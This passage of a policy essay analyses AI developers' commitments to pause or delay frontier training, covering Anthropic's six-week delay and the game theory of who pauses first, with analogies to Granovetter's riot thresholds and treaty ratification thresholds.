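Anthropic's delay of its next training run is more plausibly a response to the whole industry's situation. Amodei said that no incident had caused it, and that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

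Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models until it has better filters against misuse. None of these steps depends on what OpenAI or Google does, which makes them more useful than a conditional promise while they last. But Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking its word.

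According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time when American companies are so close. If the nearest rival were two months behind and kept its normal pace, stopping completely for six weeks would use up about 70% of Anthropic's lead. The actual loss is smaller because the delay affects only the first stage of training and the company can keep improving its existing models.

Both companies have slowed some of their work, but OpenAI cited its own failures and Anthropic its own standards. Neither has said it slowed down because a condition about a rival was met. In their clearest exchange, Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, partly to support shared safety measures, and Kaplan said he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's. Each gave up some secrecy, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up speed.

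### Who has to go first

When developers each promise to pause once the others have paused, their promises tend to preserve whatever they were already doing. Suppose there are three developers. If all three are racing, they can keep their promises and race indefinitely. If all three have paused, the promises give none of them a reason to resume, but if one does resume, the other two are no longer bound to stay paused.

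One developer's unconditional promise to pause can lead others to pause too. Suppose the first developer will pause whatever happens, the second will pause once one other has, and the third will pause once two others have. The first developer's pause prompts the second to pause, and the third then follows. If the second developer also waited for two others, the first would pause alone and the race would continue. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots. Two crowds with almost the same willingness to join in can behave very differently if one crowd lacks a single person whose joining would prompt others to follow.

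OpenAI's promise could once have helped Anthropic keep its own. Suppose Anthropic had a clear lead and OpenAI accepted it as the careful project described in OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic would delay until it had contained the danger, as its policy requires. OpenAI would stop competing, so Anthropic could delay for as long as it needed without losing its lead. If OpenAI let its promise lapse, it would keep competing and catch up, and Anthropic would then be free to end its delay even if it had not contained the danger.

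Developers can avoid having to go first by agreeing that their promises take effect together, once enough of them have signed. The threshold they choose matters a great deal. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 but can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still refuse. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 parties that together produced 55% of global emissions, and it came into force in less than a year.

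A similar rule for AI companies might start a pause only once the four or five leading developers had signed, without requiring those far behind to join. Requiring fewer signatories would make the pause easier to start, but a developer outside it could catch up while the others waited. The signatories could agree to pause only for as long as their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. Antitrust law also discourages this kind of agreement.

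A law with a fixed starting date would solve both problems for American companies, since they would all have to slow down on the same day without needing to agree among themselves. It wouldn't bind developers in China, so Amodei's last step requires the American and Chinese governments to agree on who moves first.
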